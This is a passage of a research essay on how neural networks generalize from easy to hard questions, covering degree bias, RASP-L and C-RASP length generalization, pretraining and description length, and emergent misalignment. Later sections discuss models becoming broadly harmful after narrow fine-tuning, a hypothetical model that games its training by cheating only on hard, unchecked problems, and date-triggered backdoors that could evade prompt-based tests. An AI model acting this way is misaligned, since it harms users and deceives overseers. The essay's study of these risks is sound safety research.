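Abbe and colleagues proved that the preference exists in three kinds of model, and the proofs show where it comes from. One is the *random features model*, a network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts only the output weights. The random features contain little of any long product, because the squared coefficient of a product of *k* inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/d^k. The network therefore needs squared output weights of order d^k to build that product. Training the output weights from zero ends at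 the fit with the smallest weights, which uses short products instead of long ones wherever the short ones fit the data.

The other two proofs rely on timing. They concern *linear networks*, which can only add up their inputs with weights. If one input is frozen at 1 during training, the network can account for its effect either with a weight on that input or with a constant added at the output. The constant starts changing immediately, while the weights change slowly because they start near zero and training multiplies each one's adjustment by other small weights. By the time the weights have grown, the constant already accounts for the frozen input's effect, so the network ignores that input.

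The evidence for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is experimental. A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel and uses an operation called *attention* to pass information between them. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on rules with 15 inputs. One rule was the product x₀x₁, and they left out of training every case where x₀ and x₁ are both −1. The transformers learned something very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 in those cases instead of the correct 1.

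### Reversing the choice with two inputs

The smallest version of the grue problem fits this setting. Let x₂ = 1 for easy questions and x₂ = −1 for hard ones, and let the intended rule be x₁. The product x₁x₂ is a grue-like rule because it equals x₁ on easy questions and −x₁ on hard ones.

| x₁ | x₂ | Question | Intended rule x₁ | Grue-like rule x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | easy | 1 | 1 |
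| −1 | 1 | easy | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | hard | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | hard | −1 | 1 |

The intended rule has degree 1 and the grue-like rule has degree 2, so a learner that prefers low degree picks the intended rule.

We can estimate how strongly the model prefers the simpler rule. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two of d inputs, the others are irrelevant, and a random features model assigns a penalty of exactly d to x₁ and d² to x₁x₂. The model can learn a blend of the two rules, (1 − β)x₁ + βx₁x₂, which fits every easy question for any β because x₂ = 1 on those questions. The blend's penalty is (1 − β)²d + β²d², which is lowest at β = 1/(1 + d). With 15 inputs, β is 1/16. On the hard questions, where x₂ = −1, the output is then (1 − 2β)x₁, or 0.875x₁, which has the right sign and nearly the right size.

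We can also encode the questions by replacing x₁ with z = x₁x₂ and keeping x₂ as it is. This loses no information, because x₂² = 1 and so x₁ = zx₂. But in the new coordinates the intended rule is zx₂, which has degree 2, and the grue-like rule is z, which has degree 1. The same model, trained the same way on the same labels, now puts 15/16 of its weight on the grue-like rule and gets the sign of every hard answer wrong. This is the same exchange as green for grue, except that here it changes what a physical learner does.

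There are 24 reversible ways to encode two such inputs as two others. In eight of them, x₁ or its negative is a coordinate and z is not. In another eight, z or its negative is a coordinate and x₁ is not. In the remaining eight, both are coordinates, up to sign. Both rules then fit the training data, because they are equal on every easy question, and the minimum-degree rule is their average, (x₁ + z)/2, which is 0 on every hard question. So across all 24 encodings, preferring low degree favours neither rule.

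Even with the obvious encoding, the lowest-degree rule is not always the one the trainers want. Abbe and colleagues mostly tested cases in which the product was the intended rule, and the bias toward low degree led the models to the wrong rule. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the minimum-degree rule never depends on an input that stayed constant throughout training. If harder problems depend on such inputs, a learner that finds the minimum-degree rule will ignore them.

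### Where low degree stops predicting

The preference also varies with details that seem minor. It is weaker in a random features model with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative number. Such a model may not favour a product of three inputs over a product of four. Ordinary multi-layer networks learn blends of shorter and longer products with a noticeable share of the longer one, and a large learning rate can increase that share. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the theoretical result beyond inputs of ±1.

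In transformers, the preference can depend on an input's position. Language models usually have a *causal mask*, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with this mask, but no position information, on the product of the first two inputs. When they froze the first input at 1, the models put 55% of the weight on the product and 45% on the second input alone. When they froze the second input instead, the models put almost no weight on the product. Adding position information reduced the weight on the product from 55% to 17% in the case where the first input was frozen.

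The number of irrelevant inputs also matters. A transformer trained on a product of four inputs, with one of them frozen, almost recovered the full product when there were no other inputs. Adding just a few irrelevant inputs made it learn the low-degree rule instead.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a case where a transformer didn't learn the lowest-degree rule that fit its training data. They trained it to say whether all of 20 bits were 1, using examples in which the last five bits were always 1. A minimum-degree learner would ignore those five bits, but the transformer answered every test question correctly when the researchers put a 0 among them.

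They explain that attention can search the whole input for a 0 in one step. Leaving out the last five positions would take extra work and would not improve the fit to the training data. They add that the result does not hold for ordinary multi-layer networks without attention. Changing the architecture can therefore change the answers to hard questions even when the data and the encoding stay the same. Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input matters to the rule, and that models favor low-degree rules again once there are enough irrelevant inputs. Neither team claims that its measure of simplicity applies everywhere.

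### A programming language for transformers

In many tasks the hard questions are simply longer than the easy ones. For example, a model might learn to add ten-digit numbers and then have to add twenty-digit numbers. For this kind of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues proposed a reference language called RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". It is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language that other researchers had designed to describe what transformers compute.

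A RASP-L program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as the input requires. It also restricts arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do calculations such as finding the middle of the input. RASP-L excludes such operations because position information that supports them at length 20 may not support them at length 50.

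Their simplest model of learning is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This is the preference for short descriptions from Solomonoff's theory, but with a particular language filled in. Their main conjecture is more cautious. It predicts that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One transformer can perform the task at every length.
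- The task has a simple RASP-L program.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

The last condition excludes any grue-like rule shorter than the intended one. Zhou and colleagues concede that nobody can check the condition in general, since finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably intractable.

They tested the idea on small transformers without any pretraining. Four tasks had simple programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated symbols. Models trained to count on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. The counting models did not generalize at all when the training sequences all had the same length, which fits the condition about variety.

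Three tasks had no simple program: addition, copying a sequence with repeated symbols, and *parity*, which asks whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training. It seems odd to a person that repeated symbols make such a difference to copying. If no symbol repeats, a model can look in the original for the symbol it just wrote and then write the next one. If symbols repeat, the model has to keep track of its exact place instead.

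### What a different notation does to addition

Addition is hard for a transformer partly because of how people write numbers. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the most significant digit first, but that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. The model also has to match up the digits in each column, which requires the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids.

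Zhou and colleagues put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column, so 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. They also had the model write the answer in reverse, units first, so 91 became b1a9. In this order, each carry depends only on the current column and on what the model has just written. Addition with the answer reversed has a much shorter RASP-L program than addition with the answer in the usual order.

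With both changes, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With the column letters but the usual digit order, the models seemed to succeed on randomly drawn numbers but failed completely on sums with long carries.

Random sums rarely contain long carries. A carry can pass through a column from the right only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A rule that uses only the three columns to the right would therefore leave the carry undecided in one case in a thousand. Such a rule is grue-like, but it switches with the length of the carry, not the length of the number. Testing on longer random numbers would hardly reveal it. When the researchers trained models on a balanced mix of short and long carries, the models learned to extend addition in the usual digit order too. More varied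 training data had the same effect as changing the notation, but it required correct answers to some of the harder sums.

Parity became learnable in a similar way. The researchers had the model write a running tally of "even so far" or "odd so far" after each 1, with letters to mark its place. All the models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols were perfect at length 50. The tally lets the network write out, one step at a time, a loop that it can't carry out internally. But written steps that look natural to a person made the models worse at finding the most frequent symbol. In RASP-L, those steps need a longer program than the original task.

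A rule could have a short RASP program and still be hard to learn through training. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together chaotically, at least until it finds one worth strengthening. Zhou and colleagues offer RASP-L as a way to predict behaviour, and don't claim that trained networks contain the programs.

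### From a conjecture to a theorem

Nobody had fully formalised RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task had no program in it. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a related but more precisely defined language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many earlier positions have some property, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. A program that checks whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s needs only two counts and one comparison.

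Their main theorem is about an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner starts with transformers that handle inputs of up to *n* symbols and keeps those that are correct on every input of up to *n*/2 symbols. From these it chooses one that nearly minimises a complexity measure covering the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program with suitable limits on its use of position solves the task, then for every *n* above some N₀ the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to *n* symbols, twice the length it trained on.

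One term in the measure of complexity targets something very like a grue-like switch. A transformer can have separate adjustable numbers for each position. If the training inputs stop at length 50, the network could attend to a position 60 places away in any way without making an error in training. The term penalizes this kind of attention. Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the term small.

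The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many algorithms stay below a given complexity, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once training passes the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain. The guarantee therefore depends on training lengths that keep growing, much as Solomonoff's depends on seeing the next observation. If training stops at a fixed length, the guarantee is no help unless one knows N₀, which the theorem does not supply.

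Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks are outside the class that the theorem covers. Suppose one person sees the first half of an input of 2N symbols and another sees the second half. For any task in the class, the first person can send a message of about a constant times log N bits that lets the second finish the computation. Copying an arbitrary string is outside the class because any symbol in the first half might matter, so the message would have to be far longer. Addition of *n*-digit numbers is also outside the class.

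The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings that a model has to recognise. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings where a program existed and failed where it didn't. They failed, for example, on a language that looks trivial, the strings of *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last letter other than *e* is *b*. An older kind of network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, performed strongly on all 17 languages. It can store the latest *a* or *b* in its memory, while a transformer has to find it by attention and counting.

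Position information also affects which programs are available. A C-RASP program can recognise strings of even length if it may use a repeating pattern of positions, but not if it has no access to position.

### Tests and counterexamples since 2025

Later experiments have mostly supported C-RASP as a predictor. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports training on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Across repeated runs, accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily with length for the others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same framework to predict results on retrieval and copying, where repeated symbols again matter, and examines what pretraining changes. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard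 formalism and uses an extension for vocabularies that grow with the problems.

Finding N₀, the length the training strings must reach, requires knowing the length by which any two different programs of limited size must have disagreed on at least one string. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) derives such lengths for restricted programs with one or two layers. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general, even for programs with only two layers.

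Their proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Yang and colleagues show how to write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve a given equation. Adding this program to any rule *f* as an exception gives a new rule that flips *f*'s answer whenever the string encodes a solution. If the equation has no solution, the new rule is *f* in a longer form. If its smallest solution is enormous, the new rule agrees with *f* on every string that anyone could use in training. The exception contains no date or threshold, and its program may be fairly short.

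The situation is better for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. Yang and colleagues proved that for these, training on strings of length exponential in the program's size is enough, and that shorter strings are sometimes not enough. For example, "more than 1,000 *a*s" and "more than 1,001 *a*s" are both very short rules, because each number takes only ten binary digits. But they differ only on strings with exactly 1,001 *a*s, so no training string with fewer *a*s can separate them.

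An apparent counterexample to C-RASP has made program size more important. Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity with any cap on the number of *a*s does. Transformers should therefore be able to extend capped parity to longer strings, but in experiments they failed even with a cap of about 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, trace the failure to the length of the program. To check that there are more than *k* *a*s, a program only has to contain the number *k*, so its size grows with log *k*. For parity capped at *k*, their program lists every permitted even number, and they prove that no program of size log *k* exists.

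They also show that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size. This is manageable for the counting task, because an exponential of log *k* grows only as a power of *k*, but for capped parity the number can be astronomically large. Their experiments agree, since the models extended almost perfectly to longer strings on counting and failed on capped parity. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that parity needs that many examples. Still, checking whether a program exists is too coarse a test, because its length also matters, as in Zhou and colleagues' original conjecture. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise considers C-RASP too broad for numerical guarantees and derives bounds for fixed-precision transformers with many layers.

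### What designers have to know

Designers therefore have a good deal of control over a network's reference language. They can decide which quantities appear as separate inputs, the order of the symbols, whether positions carry labels, and whether the model writes out intermediate steps. They can also change the operations available to the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat a computation as many times as the problem requires, which adds the loop that RASP-L lacks. These models generalized to longer inputs better than standard transformers did on copying, parity and addition.

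Another option is to change the training objective. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a rule whose output stays the same when all its inputs shift around in a circle, and withheld some combinations of inputs. They added a penalty for any change in the output when inputs swap places, and the error on the withheld combinations fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty was only roughly right, because it covered every rearrangement of the inputs, and only some of them leave the rule's output unchanged. The researchers still had to know that the rule had some symmetry.

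The successful changes of notation also relied on knowledge of the task. Someone who labels the columns of a sum knows which digits belong together, and someone who reverses the answer knows that carries move to the left. A running tally is most of the algorithm for parity. In the example with two inputs, a designer choosing between x₁ and z as a coordinate needs to know which stays correct when x₂ is −1, and the easy questions contain no information about that.

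Designers can have this knowledge without having answered the hard questions. The researchers who reversed the digits didn't need to work out any 50-digit sums, because they understood how addition works at every length. For questions that people can't answer reliably, designers may have no comparable understanding of the intended rule. They could make truth a rule of degree 1 by adding an input that is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but to compute that input for the hard questions, they would already need to be able to label those questions.

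## How pretraining changes which rules are cheap to learn

Most of the transformers in the length experiments started from random weights, so which rules were easy for them to learn depended on their architecture, notation and training. Fine-tuning on easy questions starts from a pretrained model, whose weights already contain procedures for tasks such as finding the subject of a sentence or adding two numbers. A rule that combines these procedures can be easy to learn even if it would take many pages to state from scratch.

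### Description length with a corpus to hand

The *conditional description length* K(h | D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the rule *h* when given D as input. D can be the pretraining text or the pretrained weights. The program can copy anything in D and run any procedure D contains, so it only needs to include instructions for locating the useful parts and any information about *h* that D lacks.

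Take the children's subtraction shortcut again, and suppose D contains a great deal of correctly worked arithmetic. The lengths below are invented:

| Rule | Length without D | Length given D |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller digit from larger in every column | 230 bits | 55 bits |
| Correct subtraction | 290 bits | 15 bits |

Without D, both rules need 200 bits for digits and columns. The children's rule needs 30 more, and correct subtraction needs 90 more to cover borrowing. Given D, the procedure for correct subtraction already exists, so 15 bits are enough to point to it. The children's rule needs the same 15 bits plus 40 more to change the procedure. Given the same training problems, a learner that halves a rule's probability for every extra bit would favour the children's rule by 2^60 to one without D, and correct subtraction by 2^40 to one with it.

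Pretraining could also have made the wrong rule easier to learn. If D consisted of uncorrected worksheets by children with this bug, the model would already have learned the buggy procedure. Ordinary text also contains a lot about which answers teachers and other readers accept, so the model may already have a concept of what the grader would accept.

A theorem called *symmetry of information*, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) includes in its background material, makes this more precise. Leaving out a small logarithmic term, the length of *h* and D together is K(D) + K(h | D), and it is also K(h) + K(D | h). Therefore

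K(h) − K(h | D) = K(D) − K(D | h).

The left side is the number of bits that D removes from the description of *h*, and the right side is the number that *h* removes from the description of D. Pretraining can therefore shorten a rule's description only to the extent that the rule helps to compress the pretraining text. Correct subtraction, for example, helps to compress a book of correct sums. But *f* and *g* give the same answers to easy questions, so any reduction due to those answers is the same for both rules. Any difference has to come from text that bears on how the rules continue beyond the easy questions.

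Nobody can compute K(h | D), but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, used this to measure how much information it takes to adapt a language model to a task. For a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

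They built short programs from compressed training examples, small sets of extra weights, or prompts, and measured each program's length in bits. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. For some of them, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained could also perform well, but they usually needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores. After further training as assistants, models reached the same performance with far shorter programs, so the later stages of training also change which rules take few bits to learn.

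These measurements are too coarse to choose between *f* and *g*. A program of 151 kilobytes has about 1.2 million bits, and a gap of 20 or 40 bits would not show up in upper limits of that size. The score is also an average over a chosen set of questions, and if all the questions are easy, a program for *g* counts as solving the same task as a program for *f*. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count Python and all its libraries toward a program's length. That is sensible, since anyone who runs a language model has them, but it is still a choice of reference language.

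### What it costs to move the weights

Fine-tuning doesn't search through programs. It starts from the pretrained weights θ₀ and adjusts them. To put a price on the adjustment, one can assume a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on θ₀, with the same spread σ for every weight. The negative logarithm of the prior is then

‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ²,

plus a constant that is the same for all θ. The numerator is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The result is in *nats*, units of about 1.44 bits.

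With σ = 0.01, moving one weight by 0.05 takes 0.0025/0.0002 = 12.5 nats, or about 18 bits, to encode. Moving 25 weights by 0.002 each, the same total movement, takes only half a nat. Under this prior, a rule therefore takes few nats to encode if many small changes can work together to produce it.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of bits needed to specify a model's weights as the length of the first part of a two-part message. The second part contains whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the labels. One can choose any prior over the weights, and the choice determines which rules have short messages.

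Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no explicit penalty of this kind, but it starts at θ₀ and takes a limited number of small steps. In a linear model, gradient descent from θ₀ ends at the nearest weights that fit the data. The random features models are a special case in which θ₀ is zero, so the nearest weights that fit are also the smallest. For a deep network, distance from θ₀ is only a rough guide to which solution training will reach.

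The distance also depends on how one parameterizes the network. Suppose the output is w₁a + w₂b, where the feature *a* follows the intended rule and *b* follows the grue-like one. On easy questions *a* = *b*, and on hard ones *a* = −*b*. Both weights start at zero, and fitting the easy questions requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The solution closest to the starting weights sets both to one half, so the output is zero on every hard question.

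If we now write the second weight as w₂ = 10v and train *v* instead, the model can compute the same functions as before, but the penalty becomes proportional to w₁² + v². The solution with the smallest penalty is w₁ = 1/101 and v = 10/101, so w₂ = 100/101. About 99% of the weight is on the grue-like feature, and the model gets the sign of every hard answer wrong. If the factor of ten is on w₁ instead, the model gets all the signs right.

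Pretraining can produce this factor without anyone writing it into the code. If it leaves a network whose internal signal for *b* is ten times as strong as its signal for *a*, then a weight on *b* needs to be only a tenth as large to have the same effect. Goodman's problem therefore applies to weights too, since a prior with the same spread in every direction is neutral only in one set of coordinates.

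Shaw and colleagues prove a version of the invariance theorem for transformers. They show that there are priors whose message lengths come within a constant of the best possible as the networks grow. As with programming languages, the constant can be larger than the gap between *f* and *g*. Even a good measure of simplicity doesn't settle what training will learn. Shaw and colleagues also built a trainable objective of this kind, and on one algorithmic task it favoured a compact solution they had constructed by hand, but standard optimisers starting from random weights didn't find that solution.

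### Solutions with more room around them

Another way to compare solutions is to ask how much room there is around each one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a theory of this by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. For a region of weights around a solution with loss ℓ, where *n* is the number of training examples, the negative logarithm of the region's probability is roughly

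nℓ + λ ln n.

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, is lower when the region is broader, meaning that more of the surrounding weights do nearly as well. If two solutions fit the easy questions equally well and their coefficients differ by Δλ, the odds in favour of the broader one grow as n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples. If Δλ = 2, the odds are a million to one after 1,000 examples and a trillion to one after a million examples.

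When the candidates were separate rules with fixed probabilities, the number of easy questions didn't affect the odds. It affects them here because each region contains many weight settings that only nearly compute the rule. More data eliminates those settings, and it eliminates more of them for a solution that needs finer tuning. Easy questions can therefore strengthen a preference between two rules that give the same easy answers, but the preferred rule may still be wrong.

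Rescaling a weight by a constant factor doesn't change λ. But in the example with *a* and *b*, every solution with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has the same λ, so λ doesn't distinguish the two rules.

Under the theory, a simpler rule can also be more probable than one that fits the data better. If the simpler rule's λ is lower by 10 and its average loss is higher by 0.01, it remains more probable until *n* reaches about 9,100. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this could make alignment harder, because a crude version of what the trainers want might be much simpler than the full version. A few hard questions in the training set might then not be enough to make the full version more probable. The formula describes ideal Bayesian learning, although they cite experiments in which ordinary training of small transformers followed a similar course.

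### The same examples after more pretraining

One can see what pretraining contributes by giving the same ambiguous examples to models pretrained on different amounts of text. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They pretrained twelve versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words and included the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion.

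They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that involved sorting sentences into two classes. In each task, the labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. For example, in one task every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", and no sentence in the second class had either property. Each test sentence had only one of the two.

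In control tasks with only one property to learn, most of the models did very well, including most of those with little pretraining. They could detect the grammatical properties, but they didn't use them when a superficial rule also fitted. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words consistently leaned towards grammar, and even it often chose the superficial rule. When the superficial property was the presence of "the", it usually sorted by grammar, even though that property fitted the training examples perfectly.

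Warstadt and colleagues also added a few examples that only the grammatical rule fitted. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. More pretraining therefore made the grammatical rules easier to learn relative to the superficial ones, as it does for subtraction in the invented table.

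Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which rule a model would adopt. They measured how easily a model can extract a property using the description length of the property's labels, which is the total number of bits needed to send them block by block. A classifier trains on the blocks already sent and then predicts the next one, and the correct labels take more bits when the classifier gave them less probability.

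A small network without pretraining that read lists of ten numbers needed about 290 bits to learn whether a list contained a 1, and about 398,000 bits to learn whether its first and last numbers were equal. In both cases, the competing rule was whether the list contained a 2. The network learned the first property when only one example in a thousand counted against the competing rule, but failed to learn the second even when a large share of the examples did.

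Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained models on 20 pairs of grammatical and superficial rules. The easier the right property was to extract compared with the wrong one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. They point out that they didn't establish that extractability causes the model's choice of rule.

A more recent project at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, extends this to 37 properties of text. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes fine-tuning a small language model on passages in which two properties always occur together. For example, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed that the model had learned to sort by language.

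Each property can be assigned a number, its *strength*, and the difference between two properties' strengths predicts which one the model will follow. These predictions were correct for 92.4% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the strengths. When the model followed property A over B and B over C, it followed A over C in 98.4% of cases. The ranking was much the same in other models, including some from different developers. So a pretrained model has a nearly fixed order of preference among rules before any fine-tuning.

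The intended rule often ranks low in that order. The weakest properties included whether a passage contains false claims, whether it is harmful, and whether it flatters the user. In one contest between falsehood and emotional tone, the fine-tuned model classified a passage about the tides by its flat tone, although every sentence in it was false. Harmfulness became more competitive in a model with 27 billion weights, but the other safety properties improved less.

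The project also added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker property. This was enough to get the other missing combination right for 69% of pairs. The addition generally failed when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most failures involved safety properties such as lying.

The arithmetic with *a* and *b* suggests that the ranking arises because a stronger internal signal needs a smaller weight. This explanation works well for a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. A property's strength for a probe depended mostly on how far the property shifted the model's average activity. For full fine-tuning, this connection was much weaker, and the project didn't find out why.

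### Bad medical advice and general misbehaviour

In all these cases, the competing rules concern different properties of the text. A grue-like rule can also have the form "behave one way here and another way there". One experiment compared how hard it is to learn a rule with this kind of condition and a rule without one.

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions that had nothing to do with medicine.

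The training data fitted two rules, "give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before" and, roughly, "be harmful". A person who read the examples would probably have expected the model to learn the first.

The researchers then tried to produce the narrow behaviour on purpose. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work well. When one example in six was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. Eliminating the general misalignment required reducing the bad advice to one example in twelve, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

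The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss for how far the model's word probabilities on other subjects moved from those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. It could therefore learn the narrow rule, but it needed the penalty to do so.

They compared the narrow and general solutions in three versions. The simplest added one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and the other two used small sets of extra weights of different sizes. The narrow solution did worse in several ways:

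- Its loss on the bad medical advice was higher, even after the researchers rescaled it to its best size.
- It typically needed larger weights to reach its lowest loss.
- Its loss rose faster when they added random noise to the weights.
- When they removed the penalty and went on training, the model went back to being misaligned in general.

In this experiment, an exception limited to one domain was harder to encode than a general trait. It required larger weights, which are less probable under the Gaussian prior, and its greater sensitivity to noise suggests that a smaller range of nearby weights would have worked. However, the two solutions didn't fit the training data equally well, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of simplicity.

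The general solution was also about twice as far from the original model as the narrow one in its word probabilities, even on medical questions. It changed the model's behaviour more even though it changed the weights less, so which solution counts as closer to the original model depends on what one measures.

The general solution fitted the medical examples better, which is odd because both solutions were supposed to give bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. A confident mistake adds a lot to the training loss. In an invented example, if the general model always gives the expected word a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22 nats. If the narrow model gives it 0.9 in 97% of cases but 0.001 in the other 3%, its average loss is about 0.31 nats.

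The researcher had offered the first explanation only tentatively. A reader replied that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the condition shouldn't fail often. The reader suggested instead that a simple policy may start working well early in training, while a complicated one works badly for a long time first.

The result is somewhat encouraging for easy and hard questions, because a rule such as "be truthful on easy questions and careless on hard ones" also contains a condition and may be harder for a pretrained model to learn than being truthful everywhere. But the result gives no reason to think a rule without a condition, such as saying what the grader would accept, would be harder to learn.

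### One short prompt, and traits with conditions inside them

A commenter on the experiment was less surprised by the result because another language model had written all the bad advice from one shared prompt, which asked for misalignment that was subtle, narrow and plausible. If a couple of sentences were enough to produce the whole dataset, something like those sentences might be easier for a model to learn than a policy with an added condition.

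This objection is a fairly strong argument about description length. The training set had thousands of answers, but they contained perhaps only a few bits of information about character. The result may therefore be weaker evidence about harmful data from many sources, which no single short instruction would reproduce. But the objection doesn't explain why the trait took so little information to specify. A short instruction can change so much only because the model has already learned what a harmful adviser is like.

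According to the same commenter, changing a model's personality also takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only when the prompt contains a certain password. But some personalities include conditions. For example, a model that has learned to be the kind of agent that games its training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones. Stated from scratch, that is a rule with an exception, but it may be a single trait for a model that has read about people who cut corners when the work gets difficult.

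This weakens the encouraging reading of the experiment. If only conditions like the password are hard to learn, the result is evidence against arbitrary grue-like rules but not against rules that some familiar character would follow. Difficulty is a very natural condition for such a rule, since people often behave differently when they don't know the answer or expect that nobody can check it.

Other evidence also suggests that such characters exist inside models as parts that training can turn up or down. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect under a range of training conditions, including reinforcement learning. They compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified several "misaligned persona" features. One of these, a toxic persona, had the most control over the effect. Fine-tuning on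 a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, likewise report that a persona direction in the internal activity of the Qwen2.5 models is a cause of the misbehaviour.

### Rules with a date in them

Goodman's own condition was a date, and language models learn a date-dependent rule from ordinary grammar. English uses "was" for years before the present and "will be" for years after it. Because the training text contains both, a model can learn this rule easily.

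van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used it to find out what year models take it to be. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, "In 1960 there", and changed the year until a present or future verb became more likely than a past one. Across 13 models fresh from pretraining, the switch came within about ten months, on average, of the date when the training text ended. In one model, they found a single direction of internal activity that carries the distinction between past and future years. Changing the activity along it changed the tense of the verb.

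So at least one model already has a part that does something very like Goodman's "before *t*". When learning a rule that switches at a date, the model could presumably reuse that part instead of learning the condition from scratch, although the researchers tested the part only on verb tenses.

Models' answers to direct questions about the current year become consistent only in fine-tuning, and they depend on a different internal mechanism from the one behind verb tense. Stating a new year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of 351 cases, but shifted the verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with altered dates shifted the tenses to the target year in only one of eight models.

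This could mislead anyone who tests a model for a rule with a date in it. The obvious test is to tell the model that it is 2035 and see whether its behavior changes. But if the rule depends on the notion of time the model uses for verb tense, the model might have the rule and still pass, because the prompt didn't change that notion.

Fine-tuning can also make a model act as if it were in a different historical period. In 2025 work on what they called weird generalization, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it took on the persona of someone in the nineteenth century. The examples fitted both a narrow rule about birds and a general one about the era, and the model learned the general one. The medical experiment had a similar result, except that the model took on a bad character rather than a persona from another period. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention the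 more worrying possibility that an adversary could plant a behaviour triggered by a change in the current year.

### Explanations that start from the data

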